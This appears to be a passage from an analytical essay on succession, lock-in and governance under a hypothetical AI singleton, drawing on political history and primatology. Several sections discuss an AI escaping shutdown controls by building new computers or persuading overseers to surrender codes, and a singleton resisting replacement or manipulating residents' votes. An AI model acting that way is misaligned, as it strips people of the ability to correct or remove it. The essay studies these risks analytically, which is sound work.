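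High rank can stay in one hyena family for generations without any rule of succession, but only if the heir is present and has support. People can give a position to someone far too weak to defend it himself. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was nearly nine months old, and adults governed in his name for the next fifteen years.

### Replacing rulers by procedure

Under hereditary rule, everyone knows in advance whom to support when the king dies. Without an agreed heir, each noble has to guess which claimant the others will back, and a wrong guess may be fatal. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that kings were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. An eldest son is also usually young enough to wait for the throne, whereas a brother of the king's own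 age may never rule unless he seizes it.

Elections let voters choose a leader's successor, and losers have a reason to accept the result if they might win next time. Term limits remove even popular leaders. Amendment rules let people change the powers of an office without overthrowing whoever holds it.

These procedures also reduce how much depends on one person. The changes of course that often follow a change of leader are poor evidence that leaders matter, because leaders tend to fall when things are already going badly. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident after the Second World War. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points. They found a strong effect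 in autocracies but no clear effect in democracies.

Their later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compares assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed. Natural deaths seem to do less to bring down a regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) covers 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. But a surviving regime can change a great deal, as China's did after Mao.

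In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton examined more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789 and put their life expectancy at 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were fairly easy to amend, probably because people who can change a document have less reason to replace it. The figure is only a rough guide to political change. France has kept much of its law and civil service through many constitutions, and a dictator can leave a constitution in force and ignore it.

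Some constitutions are meant to rule out certain changes forever. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would end its protection of human dignity or the country's division into states. But this ban depends on later generations accepting it, because if enough Germans wanted to, they could adopt a new constitution without it.

### Succession in totalitarian states

A totalitarian ruler, who tries to control nearly everything people do, can block elections and ignore amendment rules, but he still needs a successor. Caplan (2008) argued in *The totalitarian threat* that succession is the weak point of such regimes. Stalin's successors ended the mass terror, and Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

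Succession is a problem for dictators partly because they can't be sure what their heirs think. Francisco Franco, who by the end was an authoritarian rather than a totalitarian ruler, chose Juan Carlos as his successor, supervised his education and believed that he had secured the regime's future. Franco died in 1975, and Spain had a democratic constitution by 1978.

Future leaders may also lose faith in the system when they see how people live in freer countries. A regime needs loyal successors to last, so it can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it then risks falling behind its rivals. Econlib (2005) published this argument under the name "the totalitarian dilemma". A totalitarian world state would escape the dilemma because it would have no neighbours. Caplan's rough guess was a 5 per cent chance that such a state would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand.

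In a later blog post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan says he thinks later generations of dictators are generally milder, because an established regime attracts cautious careerists more than fanatics. He also thinks hereditary dictators are the most likely to give up power peacefully, since they didn't have to be ruthless to get it. North Korea is a difficult case for both claims, because the third generation of the Kim family still runs one of the world's most repressive states. But if Caplan is even partly right, a ruler that never died would be worse than a dynasty that started out equally bad, because no milder generation would replace it.

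### Why turnover could stop

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep a set of goals in force for millions of years, and possibly much longer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can.) Such permanence is one form of lock-in, which they define more broadly as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. Under this definition, lock-in can exist even if a ruler is able to change course, as long as it almost certainly won't.

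Software doesn't age, and it can move to new computers when the old ones wear out, so a superintelligent ruler would never have to hand power to an heir.

It could also check whether its goals had changed, which Franco could not do with Juan Carlos. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how a dominant power might do this with a constitution. The power would train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, store copies of that AI in several places, and make sure that every police and military machine obeyed the constitution. Because later versions of the AI would learn and change, the power would occasionally restart the original to check that they still followed the constitution, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant.

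Stored copies also allow error correction. Suppose a singleton keeps *n* copies of its goals, compares them once a year and repairs any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a chance *p* of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the copies fail independently, the chance that a majority fail together is roughly

*C*(*n*, *k*) × *pᵏ*,

where *k* is the smallest number that makes a majority and *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* copies out of *n*. The table assumes that *p* is one in a thousand.

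| Copies | Chance that a majority fail in one year | Chance that this happens within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in a million | practically certain |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 3.4% |
| 11 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 in 2 million |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the yearly risk by a factor of nearly 300, so a little extra storage greatly extends the expected time before failure. This depends heavily on the copies failing independently. A design flaw they all shared could corrupt them together, however many there were.

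A singleton would also face fewer shocks from outside, since by definition it has no rivals. *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that advanced technology would make floods and epidemics easier to manage, and that a society that had already invented nearly everything would face few upheavals from new inventions. Bostrom thought a singleton might also be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it prevent internal challenges.

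Pressure from residents might fade as well. Moral change among people may depend partly on young people who don't share their parents' values, but a singleton could design new artificial residents to approve of it. As Forethought points out, a ruler wouldn't need to watch subjects who were certain never to rebel. Such residents might sincerely support the singleton in every vote, so votes would be little evidence of whether it ruled well.

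### From ten years to permanence

A ruler might not need all these tools at the start. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a hypothetical world government that can at first secure its power for only ten years, but uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea depends on the risk falling fast enough. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, 5 per cent in the second, 2.5 per cent in the third, and so on. Its chance of never losing power is then

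0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

If it instead faced a steady 10 per cent risk every decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 0.003 per cent.

Most dynasties have wanted to make their power safer with each generation, and nearly all eventually failed. An AI would remove some of the reasons, such as incompetent heirs, but nobody has shown that the total risk would keep falling. Holden Karnofsky's series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history relied on lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls it one of the weakest parts of the series and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The technical argument shows that nothing obvious would stop a singleton from lasting a million years, but it is much weaker evidence that one would, since the oldest digital files are less than a century old.

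### Why faithful copying may not be enough

Error correction protects whatever goals the singleton has, including bad ones. Suppose its makers tell it to guarantee every resident 100 litres of water a day, forgetting that artificial residents don't drink. Every perfect copy of that instruction would contain the same mistake, so a badly specified goal is more a reason to fear permanence than to doubt it.

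Drift is a more direct threat to permanence. To govern a changing world, a singleton has to learn, and learning can change what it wants as well as what it knows. Copies that learn different things may also diverge. Checking against the original version helps with small changes, but after a thousand years the original might not understand the questions it was asked. If residents had begun to merge their minds, for example, it would need a long briefing before it could say whether two merged residents should get one share of water or two. The current version would have to write that briefing, and any bias it had acquired could affect what it included.

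New circumstances can also force a ruler to reinterpret its goals, even if their wording never changes. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court decided that tapping a telephone line outside a house was not a search, and in 1967 it decided that listening in on a public telephone was. James Madison, who drafted the amendment, died before the telephone was invented, so the Court could not settle the question by finding out what he thought about it. An original AI would at least answer such questions consistently, since every copy would reason in the same way. But its answers would still be new decisions, and a singleton might make thousands of them without breaking its constitution.

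Some goals might be open to revision from the start. An agent with a definite goal, such as planting as many orchards as possible, has a reason to keep that goal from changing, because a future self with another goal would plant fewer. But if an agent wants to do what is right and isn't sure what that is, it has a reason to keep thinking. Its makers would have locked in a method of reflection but not its conclusions, which nobody could predict.

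A ruler could also decide to give up power. *Persistent Path-Dependence* accepts that a global dictator might do this, or might reflect carefully on what he values, but considers both unlikely because dictators tend to want to keep power and needn't listen to anyone who disagrees with them. These are good reasons to be pessimistic about human dictators, but they are weaker when applied to a machine. A machine would not have had to fight rivals for its position unless its makers built it to, and it could examine the arguments against its views without needing anyone else to make them.

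These objections suggest that a singleton could rule for a very long time while its policies changed a great deal, and that residents might have no say in those changes. They do not show that it would lose power.

### Rules for changing a singleton

Residents would have more say if the singleton followed some of the rules people already use to limit how long decisions last.

| Device | Among people | Under a singleton |
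|---|---|---|
| Amendment rule | Three-quarters of US states must ratify a constitutional amendment | Residents could change the singleton's goals by a large majority in two votes ten years apart |
| Sunset clause | A law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it | A power, such as control of the river, would lapse unless residents renewed it |
| Review date | Members of an organisation agree to renegotiate its founding treaty | The singleton would have to report on its rule and accept a new settlement |
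| Fixed term | A president leaves office after two terms | The singleton would shut down or hand power to a successor |

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions require reauthorisation after a set period, such as 20 years. Its main example is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the new agreements came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States in Intelsat because the first terms were temporary.

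Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to expire, and he told Madison that a constitution should last no more than 19 years. This happens to match the life expectancy that Elkins and his colleagues found for constitutions. Jefferson got the number from mortality tables, which showed that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later. By then, a majority would be living under laws they had never had a chance to choose. If residents of a singleton stopped dying, mortality tables could no longer be used to decide when laws should expire. New minds could still arrive, though, and if residents could copy themselves, newcomers might be a majority within a day.

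*How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a certain number of years. But a very fast singleton might do 20 years' worth of thinking in minutes, leaving its human residents no time to prepare for a review. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an article for Forethought, Stefan Torges says he thinks AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". If people's values change only as they live through things, a review every few calendar decades may be more useful than thousands of faster ones.

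Residents might also depend so much on the singleton for security and water that letting it expire would be dangerous. If they thought expiry carried even a small risk of war between the powers that replaced it, they would probably renew a mediocre ruler every time. A sunset clause would give them a real choice only if they could safely transfer the singleton's power elsewhere.

### Who would enforce the rules

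Human rulers often try to evade term limits. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues found in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) that since 2000, about a third of presidents who reached the end of their permitted time in office tried to stay longer. Roughly a third of those attempts failed, and popular resistance stopped more of them than courts did. When the limits worked, therefore, it was because enough people were ready to act against the president.

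Residents could not do this to a singleton. They might build its computers to shut down unless an elected council entered a new code every year, but a superintelligence could build other computers or persuade the council to give it the codes.

The time to impose limits is therefore before a singleton forms, while others can still refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people can reach agreements to share power only before AI starts to improve itself very rapidly. Suppose one country has an 80 per cent chance of ending up supreme and its rival has 20 per cent. Both might prefer a guaranteed 80–20 split to an all-or-nothing gamble, especially if even a fifth of the future economy would be enormous. Once the leader has won, it has much less reason to agree. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares such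 deals to insurance, which a homeowner must buy before lightning strikes.

A promise made early must still bind whoever wins later. Guest (2026) sketches ways for the United States to make credible promises that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that two countries could build their military and police machines to obey a shared treaty, and let each other inspect the machines to verify this. If the inspections worked, the treaty could bind whatever power emerged, because that power would consist of machines already built to follow it.

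### Whether a singleton would keep them willingly

A singleton built to want these limits would protect them itself, which is the best answer to the question of enforcement. It could keep reform possible with the same methods that make lock-in possible, such as storing the amendment rule in eleven copies and checking each new version of itself against the original.

People sometimes limit themselves in this way. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and left the presidency after two terms, though no law required either. AI developers have also begun to write down such aims. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the California Law Review, discusses the AI company Anthropic's document on how its model, Claude, should behave. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". This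 shows that at least one developer wants an AI with such limits, but it is little evidence that a superintelligence would keep them when nobody could object.

A singleton that wanted to obey the limits on its power would still have to decide when they applied. If three-quarters of residents voted to replace it, it would have to judge who counted as a resident and whether they had voted freely, when it might have spent the previous century influencing what they wanted. Even an honest singleton would find this difficult to judge, because its own removal would depend on the answer.

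The singleton's other goals might also keep it from handing over power. If it cared about residents' welfare and expected its successor to be cruel, it would have a reason to stay. Its makers could tell it to always put the handover first, but then it would have to step aside for a tyrant who won the vote. An exception for tyrants would let it stay whenever it judged the winner to be one. A sensible compromise might be to let it delay a handover once, for a fixed time, and require it to publish its reasons so that residents could reconsider. They would still have to trust it to leave when the delay ended.

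Residents couldn't fully test in advance whether the singleton would give up power. It could give them control of the river for a year and then let them decide whether to return it. That would be only mildly reassuring, because a ruler that wanted to keep power forever could do the same without putting its rule at risk.

Even an amendment rule written in good faith must specify whether residents can amend the rule itself. If they can, one large majority could abolish it and leave everyone after them with no further choice. Otherwise, at least one part of the constitution is locked in. Locking in a right to change everything else seems much safer, although the singleton would then have to stop anyone, including a large majority of residents, from giving that right away.

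If a singleton did honour such rules, residents would have something substantial to compete for. Farmers who wanted a dam might spend years before a review looking for allies in other regions, and offer to support those allies' amendments in return. They would have reason to form something like parties, with programmes and leaders, as long as they believed the singleton would accept the result.

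## Whether the gap between animal and human politics predicts another gap

The gap between chimpanzee and human politics may offer a quicker way to predict politics under a singleton than going through it part by part. Chimpanzees have alphas and coalitions, while people have parliaments and tax returns. If the step from ape to human minds made that much difference, a superintelligence might rule in ways people couldn't imagine, just as a chimpanzee couldn't imagine a parliament.

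### The inference in steps

Written out, the argument is:

1. Human politics differs greatly from the social life of our nearest animal relatives.
2. New mental abilities caused the difference.
3. A superintelligence would exceed humans in ability by at least as much as humans exceed other apes.
4. Therefore politics under a superintelligence would differ from human politics at least as much as human politics differs from the social life of other apes.

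The conclusion also needs an assumption that the list leaves out, which is that equal steps in ability bring equal steps in politics.

No prominent writer on singletons seems to have defended the whole argument. Katja Grace's notes on how one AI project might pull far ahead of the rest, for example, discuss whether it could take over but not how it would govern. Many writers on AI do accept parts of the argument. They think a modest advantage in general intelligence gave humans language, technology and complex societies, and with them power over other animals, and they expect a superintelligence to gain similar power over humans. That claim is about who would rule, and it leaves open how much politics would change.

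The AI researcher Beren Millidge comes closer to predicting a second great change. In a talk, Millidge (2025) compared the possible joining of many AIs into one huge mind to the joining of single cells into bodies. A later blog post, which he labels "wildly speculative", describes AI as leading directly towards such a transition (Beren, 2026). However, he compares the change to the emergence of the first bodies rather than the first humans, and attributes it more to easier coordination than to greater intelligence.

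### Continuity and break

In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), de Waal borrowed the political scientist Harold Lasswell's definition of politics as who gets what, when and how. He thought chimpanzees plainly have politics by that definition. Public Seminar (2024) adds that animal politics involves much more than dominance. In a herd of wild horses, nursing mares may need to move to fresh grazing while the others would rather sleep, so the herd has to settle a disagreement among animals that need one another.

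Most people still think of politics as exclusively human, according to Oxford Politics Blog's *Should Animals Have Political Rights?*, which traces the idea to Aristotle's description of man as a political animal. But Aristotle also called bees, wasps, ants and cranes political because they share a common task. He thought humans were more political than bees because speech lets them discuss what is just. Truth and Power's *The Critique of Political Naturalism* departs from Aristotle by treating politics as a historical achievement, like other parts of human culture.

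Speech seems to matter a great deal, since without it a chimpanzee can desert an alpha but can't argue that nobody should be alpha. GLOBALCIT, a website on citizenship, describes animal politics as much less abstract than ours because it changes as animals respond to experience, not because of theories or principles.

In *The Transcendent Differences of Politics*, the economist Paul Romer argues that human politics draws on moral instincts that evolved to help members of a group cooperate against outsiders. He contrasts it with science, which he thinks is artificial enough to count as a human invention.

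Both sides are right about different parts of politics. Coalitions, peacekeeping and group decisions all have animal counterparts, while written laws, offices and elected representatives have none. The difference between human politics and that of other apes is large, but it consists mostly of additions to what they share. A parliament, for example, has rules of procedure, but it also has factions whose members maintain their alliances by socializing, much as other apes do by grooming.

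Coalitions compete for the highest position in both ape and human politics, but a unitary singleton would remove them from that contest. In that respect, the next gap could be larger than the last. In other respects it could be much smaller, because residents might keep mayors and money, which apes never had.

### Why states came so late

If greater intelligence had been enough to produce human politics, states should have appeared much earlier than they did.

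| Development | Approximate date of earliest evidence |
|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago |
| Language | Disputed, but probably at least 100,000 years ago |
| Long-lasting villages | 14,000 years ago |
| Farming | 11,500 years ago |
| States | 5,500 years ago |

States have existed for less than 2 per cent of the time since the earliest known members of our species lived. Some researchers think human brains took their present shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, but even the later date leaves about 30,000 years in which people with modern brains had no states.

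People arrived in the Americas at least 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed, and then had almost no contact with the rest of the world. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found an emperor, tax collectors, judges and crowded markets. Two separate populations had built similar institutions after they settled and began to farm. On the north-west coast of North America, people who stored salmon had hereditary chiefs and slaves without farming. Stored wealth and dense populations explain these similarities better than any new mental ability does.

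The Spanish conquest also shows that a large gap in power doesn't require a gap in intelligence. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one participant pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and huge numbers of local allies accounted for much of their success.

Ants have tiny brains but form very large societies. A member of the same group, Liso, offered them as an example of what organisation can do, and cited an estimate that they make up 15 to 25 per cent of the mass of all land animals. That is probably too high, but a 2022 estimate put their mass above that of all wild birds and mammals combined. Liso also warned that mass is a doubtful measure of success, since top predators are always rare. Ant societies have grown large without courts or elections, so size alone doesn't produce human politics either.

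Intelligence was surely necessary, because stored food alone would not lead chimpanzees to create institutions such as taxation. But the abilities that mattered may have been quite specific. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children got roughly twice as many right on tests of learning from others and communicating with them.

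If learning from one another was humans' decisive advantage, a superintelligence couldn't repeat that gain, because it would start in a world that already had language and libraries. But it might make a comparable gain in another way. Millidge points out that AIs could pass their internal states directly to one another, which might improve on speech as much as speech improved on gestures. Nobody knows whether that would lead to new kinds of politics or only make existing kinds faster.

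New abilities made states possible, but circumstances determined when states appeared and influenced what they were like. Knowing that a singleton has no rivals, needs no soldiers and doesn't die is probably more useful for predicting its politics than knowing how clever it is.

### One past case

Even if intelligence had caused the whole difference, that would be a single case. A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much a single case is worth. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it happens next time is

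(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance at 1/2 before any trials and 2/3 after one case in one trial. The increase gives some support for another gap, but not much. Even this overstates the support, because the formula treats the trials as alike.

Comparing more species weakens the pattern further. Chimpanzees and bonobos are about equally clever, but in bonobos, unlike chimpanzees, females often dominate males and neighbouring groups mingle peacefully. Elephants and dolphins are very intelligent but have nothing like a state. There is also no agreed way to measure how much two kinds of politics differ, so the conclusion's "at least as much" has no clear meaning.

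The largest difference between the two cases is that leaders and followers became cleverer together when humans evolved, whereas under a singleton the ruler might be a new kind of mind while many residents were the same humans as before.

De Waal's chimpanzees at Arnhem are a closer parallel, because they lived under human keepers far cleverer than themselves. The keepers controlled their food and shelter, and no coalition of apes could have removed the keepers. Yet the chimpanzees' politics remained recognisable, with Yeroen, Nikkie and Luit making and breaking alliances much as Ntologi and his rivals did in the wild.

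On a dairy farm, by contrast, little of a wild herd's social life survives, because the farmer usually decides which cows live together, takes their calves away and keeps few bulls. The outcomes differ because the zoo wanted a natural colony and the farmer wants milk. A singleton could also talk to its residents, which gives it far more ways to change their politics than a zookeeper has, for better or worse.

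Some people doubt that humans would still have anything important to decide. In the comments on *AI 161 Part 2*, an online AI digest, one reader found it hard to believe that people should still be making economic policy and laws once superintelligence existed. On reflection, the reader could imagine good futures in which a singleton only enforced certain firm boundaries. Residents would then still have to govern themselves, as under the light rule that Hagen described.

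### Forecasts that expect more continuity

The preprint *Road Not Taken* argues that AI will not redefine politics. It points out that a community with plenty to spare can survive bad government, so people are under little pressure to hand power to the best possible ruler. It adds that human rulers have long experience of controlling other intelligent beings, since they controlled slaves, who were more versatile and unpredictable than machines.

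The preprint predicts that nation states will compete for technology that promises permanent world domination. In its scenario, frightened peoples will ask for an almost all-powerful protector and submit to it completely in return. That protector will merge with machines before any independent general AI can take over, and may then conquer the other states and end international politics. The preprint argues that such a ruler would still be human, because people have always combined themselves with their tools.

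The observation about bad government is good, since many states have survived centuries of it. The comparison with slaves is weaker, because masters never had to control slaves far cleverer than themselves. The forecast is also less conservative than its title suggests. A conqueror no one could threaten would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, and total submission to such a ruler would be an enormous change even if the ruler had once been an ordinary person.

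In *Politics in Evolution*, Corning (2022) treats human politics as one form of a much older process, which he thinks helps cooperative groups throughout nature pursue shared goals. He explains the rise of complex societies by his "Synergism Hypothesis", which holds that cooperation spreads when it produces results the members could not get separately. He also applies the theory to the many societies that have shrunk or fallen apart. He now sees climate change as the main threat to humanity, and argues that the only way forward is a new social contract with democratic global governance, a global "superorganism".

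If a world government like this were strong enough to be a singleton, it would be a composite one, so continuity is a reasonable forecast for it. Corning's account is less informative about a ruler that doesn't depend on the ruled. By his definition, the parts of a superintelligence have politics if they pursue a shared goal, as do the bees in a hive. That definition is so broad that politics would continue under almost any outcome.

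### Monarch, tyrant or neither

Aristotle classified governments by how many people rule and for whose benefit.

| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Polity | Democracy |

(He used "democracy" for rule by the poor in their own interest, and few people today would put it in that column.)

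Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), applies this scheme to AI. A singleton whose goals match human ones would be a monarch or a philosopher king, and one whose goals don't would be a tyrant. Several competing AI powers would probably form an oligarchy. Inoue prefers an "ecosystem" in which AIs, people and companies depend on one another, because each then has a reason to keep the others going. It would resemble a polity if it worked and mob rule if it didn't.

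The scheme does separate the outcomes people care about most. Inoue chose it over the sociologist Max Weber's types of legitimacy, which would have put all the AI scenarios in the same class. But Inoue infers from the paper's definition of a singleton that the welfare of others would in principle not count, even if the makers had succeeded in giving the machine good goals. That is hard to reconcile with calling such a machine a philosopher king.

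The Conversation's *If we could talk to the animals* describes a long-standing criticism that scientists who call an alpha chimpanzee a "tyrant" may be imposing human traits on other species. Anyone who calls a machine a tyrant could be doing the same.

One way to judge such a word is to check which of its usual implications still hold. Aristotle's tyrant employs spies and foreign bodyguards, keeps his subjects poor and busy, and stops them from trusting one another. He does this because they might overthrow him. A singleton with terrible goals would have no such fear, so it might leave residents' friendships alone and still take their land. "Monarch" suggests heirs, nobles and a court, none of which a singleton needs.

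Aristotle's division between rule for the common good and rule for the ruler's own benefit also leaves out a third case. A machine whose goal was to cover the Earth with orchards would rule for neither. That would make little difference to people who lost their homes to the orchards, but calling the machine a tyrant would wrongly suggest that they could bribe or flatter it.

Aristotle saw that his scheme had a limit. In the same part of the *Politics*, he discusses someone so superior to everyone else that he would be like a god among men. Aristotle thought that laws are for equals and so could not bind such a person. The others could only banish him or obey him as a permanent king. Residents could not banish a singleton, which leaves kingship. But Aristotle reached that answer by ruling out the alternatives, so we can infer little from it about how such a king would govern. "Monarch" and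 "tyrant" are best understood as the nearest human likenesses of a singleton. They are accurate about how many rule and sometimes about whose interests the rule serves, but unreliable about almost everything else.

### Asking what problem an institution solves

A better test than either analogy is to ask what problem an institution solves, whether that problem would remain under a singleton, and whether the singleton could solve it more easily.

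Money, for example, lets people trade even when no two of them can swap directly. If a beekeeper wants bread, a baker wants boots and a cobbler wants honey, each can sell to one person and buy from another. Money also makes goods easier to compare. With 1,000 goods, people need only 1,000 prices, instead of a separate exchange rate for each of the 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs.

Money also has a less obvious function as a record of past dealings. In *Money Is Memory* (1998), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota showed that, in a broad class of economic models, a perfect public record of everyone's past dealings could do anything money does. A coin in the beekeeper's pocket is roughly a sign that she has given something to others and not yet received equal value in return. A singleton could keep the full record instead of using money.

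| Problem | Among the singleton's parts | Among residents |
|---|---|---|
| The seller doesn't want what the buyer has | Disappears, because parts with the same goals supply one another freely | Remains, though the singleton could arrange three-way swaps |
| People forget or deny what they owe | Disappears, because the parts owe one another nothing | Remains, but the singleton's records could replace coins |
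| Thousands of goods are hard to compare | Remains, as a calculation | Remains for anyone who makes their own plans |
| People would like to take more than there is | Disappears, except as a question of how best to use things | Remains wherever goods are scarce |

The test therefore supports Caleiro's point that only distinct agents use money. Money would disappear inside a unitary singleton but continue among residents, probably as entries in a record rather than cash. Residents would lose some privacy, because cash doesn't reveal who spent it. If the singleton made most goods plentiful, money would matter mainly for things that stay scarce, such as a house with a view of the river or an hour of a particular person's company. The singleton could allocate these by lottery instead, but then people who cared a lot about the view couldn't give up something else to get it.

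We can check the test against the change from apes to humans. Coalitions help weaker individuals against a stronger one. Humans still had that problem, so the test would have correctly predicted that coalitions would survive. Grooming builds trust between apes, and humans still needed trust but found a way to build it that took less time. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that people in groups of 150 would have to groom for about 40 per cent of the day, and suggested that talking took over because one person can talk to several at once. His theory is disputed, but it describes the kind of replacement the test allows for.

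The test is better, though, at predicting what will survive than what will be new. Nobody could have used it to predict bankruptcy courts, for example, because apes have no debts. A singleton may well create problems that no one has yet imagined, along with institutions to deal with them, and to that extent it is right to infer from the animal case that there will be surprises. Institutions can also outlast their original purpose, as Britain's monarchy has.

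### Features that recur because they work

Millidge applies similar reasoning to values. He argues that kindness, friendship and a sense of fairness arose because groups that cooperate can outcompete individuals who don't. Anger helps people punish cheats, and envy helps them stop anyone from becoming too powerful. Liberalism lets people with different beliefs work together without settling their differences first. If these are good solutions to common problems, a society of AIs might arrive at them too, much as unrelated species have evolved similar bodies.

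He says this requires agents with roughly equal power, some way to gain from trade, good memories and the ability to communicate. Cheating also has to be possible, or they would have no use for values that restrain it. They also can't be clever enough to work out the best action afresh in every case, because rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for minds that can't do this.

The arms race between East and West shows why memory and power matter. Each state got 10 if both stayed unarmed and 7 if both armed, and a state that armed alone got 12. Suppose the game repeats, with a chance δ of another round each time, and that if East ever arms, West arms from then on. East does better to stay unarmed if

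δ ≥ (12 − 10) / (12 − 7) = 0.4.

If there is at least a 40 per cent chance that they will meet again, restraint is the better choice even without a ruler. But if East were so strong that West could never respond, East could get 12 in every round, and no value of δ would make 10 the better choice. A singleton is in East's position relative to its residents. Millidge accepts that a singleton removes the condition of roughly equal power, so he thinks its goals matter much more than those of any one AI among many.

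Residents could still meet all the conditions with one another, so reputation and fair dealing would probably remain useful in their towns. Both might weaken if the singleton prevented all cheating. A baker who couldn't sell short-weight loaves would have no need to be honest, and her customers would have no reason to value honesty in her. Millidge concedes that many human values would fade in a world like that, and that this might be good.

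A singleton that formed by merger might also start out with some of these values. Millidge suggests that minds would join a growing supermind only if its aims appealed to them, so one devoted to paper clips would attract few members. This is plausible while minds are free to refuse, but a supermind strong enough to absorb the rest by force would no longer need to appeal to them.

Several commenters on the talk thought Millidge expected too much convergence. One argued that evolution could have given tool-using social animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. The independent rise of states in Mexico and Mesopotamia doesn't count against this objection, because humans built both. Majority choice among baboons and guineafowl is somewhat better evidence of convergence, since those species are only distantly related, but choosing a direction to walk in is very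 different from liberalism.

Another commenter accepted that machines might develop trust, reputation and alliances, but saw no reason to expect these to include humans. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be worthless to us. An institution can therefore recur because it works for someone else, while doing nothing for residents.
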